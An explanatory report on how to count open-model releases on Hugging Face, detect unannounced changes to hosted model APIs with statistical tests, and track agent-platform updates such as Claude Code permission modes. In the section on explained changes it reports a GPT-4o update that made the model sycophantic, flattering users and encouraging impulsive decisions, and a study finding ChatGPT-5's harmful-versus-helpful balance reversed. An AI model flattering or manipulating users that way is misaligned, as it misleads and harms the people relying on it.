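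Counting repositories can also put unexpected companies at the top. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarizes the hub's summer report of 14 August, says the chip makers AMD and Nvidia published the most new open models in 2026, with more than 200 each. Both have reason to publish model versions that run well on their own chips, and some of these are probably conversions of other companies' models.

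Other people keep adding repositories long after the launch. *Economies of Open Intelligence* describes a growing layer of intermediaries who quantize, fine-tune or repackage models. The AI Wire reports that Alibaba's Qwen team published only 54 of the 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers. Somebody studying access might want to count these conversions, but they aren't new models developed by Alibaba.

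Conversely, some repositories contain several checkpoints. *Four weeks of open weights* (2026), a report on launches in June and July 2026, leaves Giga-World-1 off its chart of model sizes because it comes as a set of checkpoints. One repository can therefore contain only a small part of a launch, or more than one checkpoint.

### Growth since 2023

Stanford HAI charts Hugging Face uploads by quarter, in thousands of models.

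| Year | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 53 | 70 | 96 | 102 | 321 |
| 2024 | 118 | 156 | 260 | 217 | 751 |
| 2025 | 297 | 295 | 257 | 332 | 1,181 |

Uploads rose by 134% in 2024 and by 57% in 2025. An independent estimate for early 2025 supports the chart. TechInsights (2025) found about 140 new models an hour, or about 302,000 in a 90-day quarter, compared with Stanford's 297,000.

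The AI Wire reports that the number of public model repositories rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million between January and August 2026. That is 530,000 more in about seven months, or about 2,500 a day. The rate was about 3,600 a day in the last quarter of 2025 and 3,200 a day for 2025 as a whole, based on Stanford's figures, so growth appears to have slowed by between a fifth and a third.

However, the two figures measure different things. Stanford counts uploads, whereas the change in the total is uploads minus the models that owners deleted or hid, including old ones. A single spam clean-up could reduce that change even if people uploaded just as many models.

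Comparing the site's total model counts over time is a fairer test. Hugging Face passed one million public models in September 2024, according to The Decoder's *Hugging Face is growing fast*, and had 2.43 million in January 2026. That is a net gain of about 3,000 a day, compared with 2,500 a day afterwards. Stanford's upload counts for roughly the same fifteen months add up to 1.40 million, close to the 1.43 million increase in the total, so either few models were deleted or deletions hardly affect Stanford's series. Growth therefore probably slowed by about a sixth in 2026. That is within the range of earlier fluctuations, since uploads fell by 17% between the third and fourth quarters of 2024 and then rose by 37%.

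More recent figures are too vague to settle the matter. Hugging Face published its autumn report, Reynolds's *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (2026), on 30 November. According to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news article about the report, the site now has "more than three million" public models, which would be true at almost any plausible growth rate since August. The article also gives about two million new repositories in the first ten months of 2026, but these include datasets and Spaces, which are small web applications hosted on the site. At 2,500 new models a day, about 760,000 of those repositories would be models.

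Reports also often cite the time between new repositories. The Decoder's report gave ten seconds, and 鉅亨網's *中國開源模型超車美國 全球下載占比41%、熱門前六全包*, a Taiwanese report from July 2026, gave seven. One every seven seconds is about 12,300 a day, nearly twice the 6,600 a day implied by two million in ten months. Private repositories probably explain most of the difference. In 2024, Hugging Face's co-founder Clément Delangue said the site hosted nearly as many private models as public ones.

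Upload counts are also becoming a weaker measure of how many people are active. In September 2026, software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories. 凤凰网科技 does not give the share for models alone, but agents can upload variants far faster than people can, so uploads can increase without more developers.

### Models on other hubs

Hugging Face's totals leave out models that developers publish only elsewhere. Alibaba runs its own hub, ModelScope. TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* reports that Alibaba claims more than three billion Qwen downloads and over 300,000 derivatives, while Hugging Face counts 2.05 billion downloads in 2026 and 151,448 derivatives. Activity on ModelScope may explain part of the gap, but Alibaba could also be defining derivatives more loosely.

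Adding totals from several hubs would overcount models, because developers often upload the same model to more than one. A count across hubs should match models by developer, name and version, or by comparing the weight files, and then date each model from when its full weights first appeared on any hub. This matters most for Chinese developers. Stanford HAI similarly warns that its software figures cover GitHub but not the Chinese code-sharing sites Gitee and GitCode.

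### Tracing models through family trees

Researchers can group derivatives with their originals by using the base-model field, which lists a model's parent. They follow these links upward from each model until they reach one with no listed parent. That model is the root, and every model that traces back to it belongs to the same family. Laufer and colleagues applied this method to 1.86 million models. They found that two models with the same parent tend to resemble each other more than either resembles the parent. They also found that model pages get shorter and rely more on templates further down the tree, so the models that most need tracing tend to have the poorest documentation.

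If an uploader leaves the field empty, a derivative looks like an original model, so the count of base models is too high and the count of derivatives too low. Horwitz and colleagues call their atlas preliminary because it covers only the documented part of the hub. For the rest, they propose inferring descent from the models themselves, using regularities in how people train and convert them. This method doesn't depend on what uploaders report, but comparing weights takes far more work than reading a text field.

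Even a correct entry can point to an intermediary. Constellation Research quotes the summer report's finding that Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized and ready-to-tune copies of other developers' models, is the third-largest source of derivatives after Qwen and Google. Someone who fine-tunes Unsloth's copy of a Qwen model may name Unsloth's page as the parent. The new model would then count toward Unsloth's total if only direct children are included, but toward Qwen's if the whole tree is included. Merged models have several parents, so adding up family totals can count them more than once.

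Published counts for Qwen show how much these choices matter. Most come from Hugging Face's three 2026 reports, and one comes from *hf derivatives monthly*, a table that sorts derivatives by type.

| Count | Rule | Qwen derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| Spring report | Qwen as the base | Over 113,000 |
| Spring report | Any model with a Qwen tag | Over 200,000 |
| *hf derivatives monthly* | Sorted by type | 134,553 |
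| Summer report | Qwen-based models | 151,448 |
| Autumn report | Models built on Qwen | Over 170,000 |
| Alibaba, August | Not stated | Over 300,000 |

The two counts in the spring report differ by about 87,000 models, more than twice the number of derivatives Qwen gained between the spring and summer reports. The tag count probably includes models whose uploaders named no parent, but a tag is weaker evidence of descent than a named parent.

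According to the summer report, Qwen gained 180 to 210 new derivatives a day throughout the first seven months of 2026. That would add 38,000 to 45,000 derivatives, so the total at the start of the year would have been about 110,000. This fits the spring figure if Hugging Face collected it in January. At this rate, Qwen accounts for 7% to 8% of the daily net growth in public models. Hugging Face takes the steady growth as evidence that individual launches are not the only cause. The figure therefore measures how many people build on Qwen, and it could stay high during months when Alibaba released nothing.

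The type of derivative also matters. In *hf derivatives monthly*, 94,320 (70%) of Qwen's derivatives are adapters. Black Forest Labs, a developer of image models, has 38,823 derivatives of only 17 base models, and 97% of those derivatives are adapters. A hobbyist can make an adapter in an afternoon, so counting one as equal to a new base model would be misleading.

The same table evidently misclassifies some models. It lists no merges for any organisation, although merging is common. It also lists only 9,564 quantized Qwen models, far fewer than the 28,531 GGUF conversions in the summer report. Even if every Qwen derivative added between the two counts had been a GGUF conversion, the quantized total would have reached only about 26,500. At least 2,000 conversions must therefore be listed under another type or missing from the table, and the true number is probably much higher.

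### From all uploads to launches

A practical filter for one month of uploads could work like this:

1. List every model repository created that month, and save the list.
2. Keep models that name no parent, and models whose parent comes from the same developer.
3. Keep those from a fixed list of established developers.
4. Combine sizes and formats that a developer published together into one launch.
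5. Keep launches whose downloads pass a threshold at a fixed age, such as 30 days.

Step 2 needs the exception for parents from the same developer because a filter that removed every declared derivative would remove QwQ-32B. Alibaba released QwQ-32B as a new model with new weights, but its declared base is Qwen2.5-32B.

This step still leaves in far too many repositories. The eight organisations with the most derivatives in *hf derivatives monthly* have about 353,000 between them. Subtracting these from the 2.96 million public models leaves 2.6 million, which is certainly more than the number of original models. The remainder must include derivatives of less popular models, tests, student projects and many repositories with an empty base-model field.

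The list of developers in step 3 removes most of this clutter. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which studies the adoption of open language models, follows about 1,500 mainline models, or roughly one in 2,000 of those on the hub. However, a fixed list misses newcomers. A list based on the hub's 2024 releases would have left out Baidu. Hugging Face reports that individual users were the fourth most common source of new trending models in 2025, so a list of companies would also miss some of those models. The list should therefore have a published rule for adding developers, and each addition should also apply to earlier months.

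Downloads are heavily concentrated, so step 5 removes many models whatever threshold it uses. According to the summer report's figures, 14.4% of models have ever reached 200 downloads, and 1.5% of repositories receive 99.2% of all downloads. The table below applies those shares to the 29 days from 16 June to 14 July 2026, assuming 2,500 new models a day.

| Group | All public models, August 2026 | The same share of 29 days' uploads |
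|---|---|---|
| Every repository | 2,960,000 | 72,500 |
| At least 200 lifetime downloads | 426,000 | 10,400 |
| Top 1.5% by downloads | 44,400 | 1,090 |
| Notable releases | – | 15 |

The last row is the total from *Four weeks of open weights*, which counts one main repository for each model. This total works out to one notable release for about every 4,800 uploads. The middle rows show only the rough scale, because nobody can yet know how many of those uploads people will use, and new models may do better or worse than old ones.

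The percentages in Hugging Face's spring report and the summer figures should not be read as a trend. The spring report says that about half of all models had fewer than 200 total downloads. With more than two million public models, that leaves about a million with 200 or more, but the summer figures leave only 426,000. Lifetime downloads can't fall, so the two reports must have used different sets of models or counting methods, unless owners removed more than half a million of those models in between.

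The spring report also says that the 200 most-downloaded models, or 0.01% of the total, receive 49.6% of all downloads. Stanford HAI gives the same percentage, using data from Longpre and colleagues, but describes it as the share of the top 200 models of each week from March 2020 to August 2025. If Hugging Face took its figure from that data, the 49.6% went to a changing group that included far more than 200 models over five years.

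Download thresholds also favour small models. Models with under a billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights) account for 83% of all-time downloads, and those with over 100 billion account for 1%. A single threshold high enough to exclude unused small models could also exclude some of the strongest open models, because few people have the hardware to run them. *The ATOM Report* avoids this problem by comparing models with a baseline for their group. Someone who needs only a list of launches could instead skip step 5 for the largest models and accept that the list will include a few that nobody used.

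### How long open models stay in use

Attention to a new open model fades quickly. According to Hugging Face's spring report, *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, by Choksi and colleagues, found that engagement lasts about six weeks on average and peaks almost immediately after release. The number of models receiving attention at any time is roughly the release rate multiplied by the average duration of engagement. With 15 notable releases in 29 days and six weeks of engagement for each, about 22 notable models would be competing for developers' attention at once. This assumes that notable models hold attention for as long as the average model in the study, and they may well hold it longer.

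Hugging Face argues that developers need frequent updates to stay relevant, and cites DeepSeek's V3, R1 and V3.2 as a series that kept the company competitive. Developers who believe this have a reason to release more often, because attention spans are short. But DeepSeek's models were also unusually good, so its success is weak evidence that frequent releases themselves helped.

Models stay in use much longer than they attract attention. None of the 25 most-downloaded models in the summer report came out in 2026, and 13 date from 2022. The small model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which turns text into numbers that search software can compare, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months but only 5,156 likes. It averaged about 7.3 million downloads a day, while all 15 models in *Four weeks of open weights* together received 4.3 million in 30 days. Much of that traffic probably comes from software that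 fetches the model automatically, but developers chose to build that software on the model and have had no strong reason to replace it.

Larger models can also keep their users after newer ones come out. AI World reports more than 500 million downloads in one year for Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2, both released the year before. Unlike a hosted model, an open one has no retirement date, because people who have downloaded the weights can keep using them even if the developer deletes the repository. To count the open models in use at once, an analyst therefore has to choose an end point for each, such as the month when downloads fall below a tenth of their peak. Under that rule, a model can drop out of the count while thousands of people still run it.

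## Detecting unannounced changes to hosted models

A hosted model can change while its name stays the same. Outsiders see only its answers, so they can detect unannounced changes only by testing the model repeatedly. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 hosted models this way for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, and none confirmed one.

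### How a change can hide behind a name

A provider can move an alias, edit a system prompt or alter a default effort level without changing the model's name. A router can also send some requests to another model or to servers with a different configuration. Chauvin and colleagues report that Grok users on X got a version with an altered prompt three times in 2025. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the changes and a bad update for the third.

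A company that hosts a model may also quantize it to save money, and many companies host open-weight models they didn't develop. Finally, a fault in the serving software, which runs the weights and turns their output into text, can make answers worse without anyone intending a change.

Providers' documentation says which names can move.

| Name | What it refers to | Can the model behind it change? |
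|---|---|---|
| `claude-opus-5` | One fixed snapshot | No, though the serving software can |
| `claude-sonnet-4-5` | The newest dated snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 | Yes |
| `chat-latest` | The latest Instant model in ChatGPT | Yes |
| `gpt-5.6` | An alias for GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes, in principle |
| Daybreak Blue | An alias for frontier models with safeguards for defensive security work | Yes |
| Daybreak Red | An alias for advanced cybersecurity models | Yes |

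The descriptions of `chat-latest` and the Daybreak names come from an August 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Models*. The Daybreak names are the loosest because each covers a class of models, so OpenAI could replace one model with a quite different one and the description would still be true. Anthropic goes further and promises that the weights behind a stable model ID stay fixed. That promise rules out changed weights if the model starts behaving differently, but it doesn't rule out other causes, and Anthropic tells customers that the most likely one is an update to the serving infrastructure.

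A copy of OpenAI's API reference on another site classes changes in behaviour between snapshots as backwards-compatible and tells developers to expect them. OpenAI promises to list such changes in its changelog, but the history of an alias can still be hard to reconstruct. In the forum thread *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a developer asked when `gpt-4o` had switched to the August 2024 snapshot. The reply listed aliases and their current snapshots but gave no dates for the switches.

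Providers publicly announce some updates that leave a model's name unchanged. For example, OpenAI announced in its release notes that it was updating GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and the API on 28 May 2026. Counting model names would miss this update.

### Testing one endpoint

An endpoint is the address at which one provider serves one model. To monitor an endpoint, a tester chooses a fixed set of prompts. The tester must also give an explicit value to every setting the API offers, such as effort, randomness and maximum length, because otherwise a changed default will look like a changed model.

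The tester then has to collect several answers to each prompt, because a hosted model's answers vary even when nobody has changed the model. The software usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Those probabilities also fluctuate slightly, since they depend on the hardware and on which other customers' requests the server is processing at the same time. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) measured this variation by running each of two GPT-3.5 snapshots twice on the same opinion survey. The two runs gave different answers to 2.8% of questions for one snapshot and 7.0% for the other.

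Next comes a measure of how far apart two sets of answers are. A common choice is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the similarity of answers within each set to the similarity between the sets:

MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)]

P and Q are the distributions of answers on two days. The answers x and x′ are independent draws from P, y and y′ are independent draws from Q, and E is the average over these draws. The kernel k measures how similar two answers are. If the two distributions are the same, all three averages are equal and the result is zero. Published MMD figures need care because Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use the name for this squared quantity, while *Regularized $f$-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) uses it for the square root.

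Suppose the prompt asks the model to choose blue or green, and the tester collects ten answers a day. On Monday the model gives seven blues and three greens, and on Tuesday three blues and seven greens. Let k be 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't.

- Two different answers from Monday match in 48 of 90 ordered pairs, or 0.533. Tuesday's figure is the same.
- An answer from Monday matches one from Tuesday in 42 of 100 pairs, or 0.42.
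- The estimate of MMD² is 0.533 + 0.533 − 2 × 0.42, or about 0.227.

*AgentProv* (2026), which identifies providers by the tools their models choose in set situations, uses a shortcut that this kernel allows. It computes the squared distance between the answer frequencies, which here is (0.7 − 0.3)² + (0.3 − 0.7)² = 0.32. This is higher than 0.227 because the shortcut also compares each answer with itself, and those pairs always match.

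A permutation test can show how often chance alone would produce a distance as large as 0.227. The tester pools all 20 answers, shuffles them, splits them into two groups of ten and recalculates the distance. After many shuffles, the p-value is the share that gave a distance at least as large as the original. In this example it is 0.18, so even a drop from seven blues to three is weak evidence that the model changed. With 40 answers a day in the same proportions, the p-value would be about 0.0007.

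Exact matches are almost useless for longer answers, because two paragraphs are rarely identical even if they come from the same model. Gao and colleagues instead count the positions at which two answers have the same token. This Hamming kernel needs fewer samples, but it misses changes that leave the frequency of each token at each position the same. For example, it would give a distance of zero between a model that answers "red red" or "blue blue" equally often and one that answers "red blue" or "blue red" equally often.

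The last step is to control false alarms over time. A daily test with a threshold of 0.05 will raise about 18 false alarms a year on a model that never changes. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests, known as a Bonferroni correction, gives 0.05 / 365, or about 0.00014, and keeps the chance of any false alarm during the year to at most 5%. The lower threshold makes the test less sensitive and requires more computing, because measuring a p-value that small takes at least 7,300 shuffles.

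After an alarm, the tester should collect fresh answers and repeat the test on those alone. If the second test confirms the change, the new behaviour has to become the baseline. Otherwise one update will set off an alarm every day and look like dozens of updates. Comparing each day only with the day before avoids that problem, but it can miss a change introduced gradually over several weeks.

### Changed behaviour and lost ability

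Chen and colleagues compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Most of the study's results do not show GPT-4 getting worse, although the study became famous as evidence that it was.

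The first version of the study tested only prime numbers, and Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported its result, a fall in accuracy from 97.6% to 2.4%. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique of the study, repeated the test with 500 composite numbers. The March snapshot called almost every number prime and the June snapshot called almost every number composite, so the apparent drop was mostly a change in which answer the model guessed. The critique distinguishes capability, which comes mainly from pretraining, from behaviour, which developers can change cheaply with fine-tuning.

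The revised study added composite numbers, and the March snapshot still did much better. This is consistent with the critique, which used harder composites with no factors below 30. The revised study drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, many of which are even or end in 5. If the March snapshot still got 97.6% of the primes right, it must have got about 70% of these easier composites right too. The March snapshot wrote out its steps, as the prompt asked, in answers averaging 638 characters. The June snapshot's answers averaged 3.9 characters, about the length of "[No]". It had stopped following the instruction to reason, which is a real loss for users but doesn't show that it could no longer do the arithmetic.

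The programming result is clearer. GPT-4's June snapshot failed the original test far more often than the March snapshot because it had started to put formatting marks around its code, which the automatic judge rejected. After Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the success rate was 52% for March and 70% for June, so the newer version wrote better programs.

Accuracy scores can also hide changes. On a medical exam, GPT-4's score fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. A monitor that records the answers will therefore catch more changes than one that records only the score.

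The study is limited as evidence of silent updates because it compared two separately named snapshots. It shows how much an alias can change when it moves from one snapshot to the next, but not how often that happens. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues more recently tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through a single API name that OpenAI can point at updated versions. The balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed by the second test. Something had changed at least once, but two tests can't show how many updates there were. *A Calibrated Instrument* also notes that none of the drift studies it reviews gives the smallest change its method could detect, so when one finds no change, readers can't tell how large a change it could have missed.

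### Checking endpoints against published weights

Testers of open-weight models can run the original weights themselves, so they don't need old answers for comparison. Gao and colleagues tested four of Meta's Llama models this way. They first tried their test on models they had deliberately altered, using 25 prompts made from Wikipedia text and an average of ten answers to each. With the Hamming kernel, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it caught a typical alteration about three times in four. It was much weaker at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, a mild and common way to save memory.

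"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" tested 31 commercial Llama endpoints run by nine companies in the summer of 2024. It counted Meta's weights run at either 32-bit or 16-bit precision as faithful to the original and used a significance threshold of 0.01. Eleven endpoints failed, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Some of the differences were large. The output of Perplexity's Llama-3 8B differed from that of Meta's weights about as much as the output of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, did. Only two of the nine providers had disclosed optimizations that would alter the output. One was Together AI, which co-author Percy Liang co-founded and whose endpoints all passed. According to the paper, which discloses this connection, no provider saw the results before publication.

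The 11 failures can't be counted as 11 updates, because one test can't show when a difference began. An endpoint could have differed from Meta's weights since its first day. A large distance also doesn't necessarily mean worse answers. On a set of programming tasks, differences in output explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy gaps between endpoints.

A test by Zhu and colleagues, described in *DiFR* (2025), needs fewer answers from the provider. It takes one answer per prompt from the endpoint and typically 100 from a trusted local copy, then checks where the endpoint's answer ranks by probability among the local ones. If the models are the same, all ranks should be equally common. The test again requires the weights, so it can't check Claude or GPT.

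### Watching the probabilities

Some APIs return the log probabilities of the most likely next tokens along with the chosen token. Chauvin and colleagues use these to monitor models cheaply enough to check them every hour. They send the single letter "x", request one token back, and record each candidate's log probability. They then average these values for each candidate over many requests, compute the mean absolute difference between the averages from two periods, and apply a permutation test.

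To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open models by fine-tuning them, adding noise to the weights or deleting some weights. They scored each method by how often it gave a changed model a higher distance than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Log probabilities scored 0.915, a short algebra test 0.878, and the Hamming test 0.670. The log-probability method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Running it hourly for a year would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the Hamming test and $332 for the algebra test. The comparison slightly disadvantages the Hamming test, because Chauvin and colleagues designed the benchmark around very small changes and Gao and colleagues were looking for larger ones.

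The field study was much less sensitive than the laboratory one. It covered a combined 42.8 years of endpoint monitoring, or about 375,000 hours. Testing every hour at a significance threshold of 0.05 would have produced almost 19,000 false alarms. Chauvin and colleagues therefore reported a change only if the distance between two adjacent windows of 24 samples was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and above 1.0. A distance of 1.0 means a typical candidate's probability had risen or fallen by a factor of about 2.7. Small updates that the method could find in the laboratory would not have passed this filter.

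| Provider | Endpoints | Endpoint-years | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Thirty-four of the 37 changes affected open-weight models, whose published files had presumably stayed the same while the hosts changed something else. Two changes were counted twice because they appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model, so there were at most 35 separate events. Another was probably a superficial change in how the software turns tokens into text, because the token probabilities had not changed.

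The absence of detected changes at OpenAI over 6.9 endpoint-years is reassuring for customers who use its fixed snapshots, but it doesn't prove stability. If changes happen at random, a true rate of 0.43 per endpoint-year would still produce none over that period about one time in 20. Changes too small to trigger the alarm would also have been missed.

The bigger problem is limited coverage. Of the 710 endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, only 164 returned log probabilities. The ten providers in the field study did not include Anthropic or Google. Providers can also block the method, deliberately or not. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which stopped the one-token test there, although it still worked on OpenAI's own API.

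### Two changes that the companies explained

OpenAI has published a detailed account of a deliberate update to GPT-4o, and Anthropic has published one of three faults in the software that serves Claude. In both cases, users noticed the change before the company explained it.

| | GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| First change | 24 April 2025 | 5 August 2025 |
| Company recognised a problem | By 27 April | Late August |
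| First fix | 27 April | 2 September |
| Detailed public account | 2 May | 17 September |
| Days from first change to that account | 8 | 43 |
| New model name | None | None |

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the rollout of a GPT‑4o update finished on 25 April. The update made the model sycophantic: it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread complaints before the rollback and dates OpenAI's first statement to 29 April. That statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

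OpenAI had missed the problem in its own tests. Automated evaluations and a trial with a small number of users both gave good results. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and released the update. A distance test on fixed prompts might well have detected the update on the first day, but it would have shown only that the answers had changed, and people would still have had to read them to see what was wrong.

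OpenAI admitted that it had not proactively announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, all under the same name. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future.

The faults in Claude were harder to find because most requests were unaffected. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) says that the first fault, which began on 5 August, sent 0.8% of requests for Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August increased the share, which peaked at 16% for an hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong servers.

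On 25 August a second fault began inserting stray text, such as Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions. The third fault came from new code for choosing tokens, which exposed a compiler bug that could discard the most likely token. The postmortem gives both 25 and 26 August as the date of that code. Anthropic said it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

Complaints began in early August, but Anthropic couldn't tell them from the usual variation in feedback. Its evaluations didn't detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) reports that the company had identified the causes and put fixes in place by 12 September.

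An outside monitor would also have struggled to detect the fault. If a fault affects a share s of requests, the squared MMD is s² times what it would be if every request were affected. That is about 1/15,600 of the full value at 0.8%, and still only 1/39 at 16%. A monitor that sent Sonnet 4 one request an hour in early August would have had about a one in six chance of encountering the fault on a given day. On Amazon's cloud service, the fault peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. On Google's, it stayed below 0.0004%, so a monitor there would almost certainly have missed it.

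### Why the total is only a lower bound

Outsiders can only establish a minimum number of silent updates, and only if they control false alarms and remove duplicates. For the 189 endpoints in the field study, that minimum is close to 35, and the true number is probably much higher. When Chauvin and colleagues asked Nebius about its suspected changes, the company declined to give details but said it makes changes regularly.

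Periodic tests can also miss a change that is reversed before the next test. Between 23 and 30 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, patched the new version's instructions and then restored the old one. Somebody who tested the model only on those two dates would have found little or no difference, because both tests would have measured the old version, apart from any remaining edits to the system prompt. Hourly tests would catch a sequence like that, but not a fault that affects one request in a hundred.

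Researchers could compare the results of two independent monitors to estimate how many changes both miss. If one finds 12 changes, the other finds 10, and 6 appear in both sets, the standard estimate of the total is 12 × 10 / 6, or 20 changes. But both monitors would tend to miss the same small changes, so the estimate would probably still be too low.

A count of detected changes should not be added to a total of model releases, even if it is a good lower bound on unannounced changes. A log-probability test cannot distinguish new weights from a new system prompt or new hardware, so 35 detected changes could include no new models. The count should go in a separate column, with the number of endpoints, the interval between tests and the smallest change the test could detect. Only the provider's deployment records could give an exact count. Even then, somebody would have to decide whether to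 count Claude's routing fault as one change or to count its start on 5 August, its spread on 29 August and Anthropic's fix separately.

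## Counting updates to agent platforms

Developers of agent platforms publish so many update notes that most entries mean little on their own, whereas unannounced changes to hosted models leave no public record. In October 2026 Anthropic published notes for 26 versions of Claude Code, only one of which added a new model. That month OpenAI released seven or eight main versions of the command-line tool for its rival coding agent, Codex, or roughly ten times as many if test builds are counted.

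### The parts of an agent product

An agent product has at least five parts that can change separately. The examples below come from Anthropic's (2026) Claude Code changelog.

| Part | What it does | Example from autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Decides what to do next | Haiku 5.5 became the default Haiku model (7 October) |
| Client software | Runs on the user's computer and shows the work | The terminal's vim mode gained a shortcut for jumping between brackets (15 October) |
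| Tools and connectors | Let the model act on files, websites and other services | Cloud sessions gained a built-in command for reaching GitHub (2 October) |
| Permissions | Decide which actions need a person's approval | Claude began asking before it runs a code checker called pyright (5 October) |
| Server-side settings | Control the installed software from a distance | On Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, Claude Code began loading model settings from a file that Anthropic hosts (26 October) |

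Server-side settings and the model can both change without a new version of the client. When OpenAI launched GPT-5-Codex, it said in *Introducing upgrades to Codex* that it would regularly update the snapshot behind that name.

For research on what agents do unattended, a change in default permissions can matter more than a new model, but a list of model releases leaves it out. On 28 September 2026, Anthropic released a version of Claude Code that added Sonnet 5.5 and also changed the default permission mode. Sessions in the terminal and in the VS Code editor now start in auto mode unless somebody has chosen another setting. In auto mode, a classifier checks Claude's actions, and Claude can carry out the ones that pass without waiting for a person. After this update, a programmer who kept using an older model could have an agent that worked with less supervision, while one who switched to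 Sonnet 5.5 but had already chosen a stricter mode got a newer model with the same supervision as before.

New tools can have a similar effect. On 13 November OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet, which lets ChatGPT's agent pay for things as well as find them. According to OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes, the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then authorizes the payment with a face or fingerprint scan. That step limits the damage the agent can do if it makes a mistake. A list of OpenAI's models for that week would include GPT-6.2 Astra but omit ChatGPT Wallet.

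A useful record of permission changes would include each change's direction, because a later change can reverse an earlier one. On 29 September Anthropic extended auto mode to some unattended sessions, including those on other companies' clouds. On 16 October it moved those sessions back to the default mode. Each change came in a separate version, so a count of permission changes gives two, even though the rules for those users ended up roughly where they started.

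### What the public records contain

Changelogs are the easiest records to read, but they leave out some version numbers. Anthropic's changelog for 10 to 18 April 2026 has only ten entries for the 14 version numbers from 2.1.101 to 2.1.114. Anthropic may have published the other four without notes or never published them at all.

A package registry can help settle such cases. Programmers install software from registries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, which record when each version became available. DepScope, a site that reads registry data, listed 472 versions of Claude Code on npm by 24 July 2026. *Claude Code Release Pulse* (AR, 2026) counted 385 in the changelog from 2 April 2025 to 3 September 2026. Some of the extra npm versions date from the five weeks before the changelog count begins, but the changelog count also ends six weeks later than the npm count. Anthropic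 must therefore have published dozens of versions without notes.

Registry dates are also more reliable than changelog dates. The changelog has three entries for 19 September 2025. Snyk's *@anthropic-ai/claude-code vulnerabilities*, a security firm's copy of the npm record, lists one version for that day and one for each of the two days before. Anthropic probably dated some entries by when it added the notes. The changelog also puts an entry for 17 October 2025 above one for 18 October, although newer versions should come first.

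A different weakness of registries is that one build can appear several times. Snyk's *@openai/codex* lists 2,466 versions of Codex as of May 2026, including separate entries for the same test build on Windows and Linux, and for two kinds of processor on each. Counting every entry as a separate release would imply that OpenAI had released Codex about six times a day since launching it in April 2025.

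Developers also publish updates through GitHub, where each release has its own dated page. The Codex pages are useful because they list the individual code changes in each version, but they don't cover everything called Codex. OpenAI documents a desktop app, an editor extension, a command-line tool and a web version, each of which can change separately. Releasebot's copy of OpenAI's notes, *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), lists seven versions of the command-line tool and four of the app for 1 to 18 November. The app's entry for 5 November describes a change that arrived on 8 November, so at least one update has no entry of its own.

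At the other extreme, Anthropic's release notes page for Claude Code had only six entries between February and June 2025. They cover milestones such as the research preview on 24 February and general availability on 22 May. The page is more useful than hundreds of npm entries for tracing the product's history, but it is almost no use for measuring cadence.

### Version numbers and test builds

Under semantic versioning, a common convention, a version number has three parts. Developers raise the first for changes that break existing uses, the second for new features and the third for fixes. A researcher could try to identify the important updates by counting changes in the first two parts.

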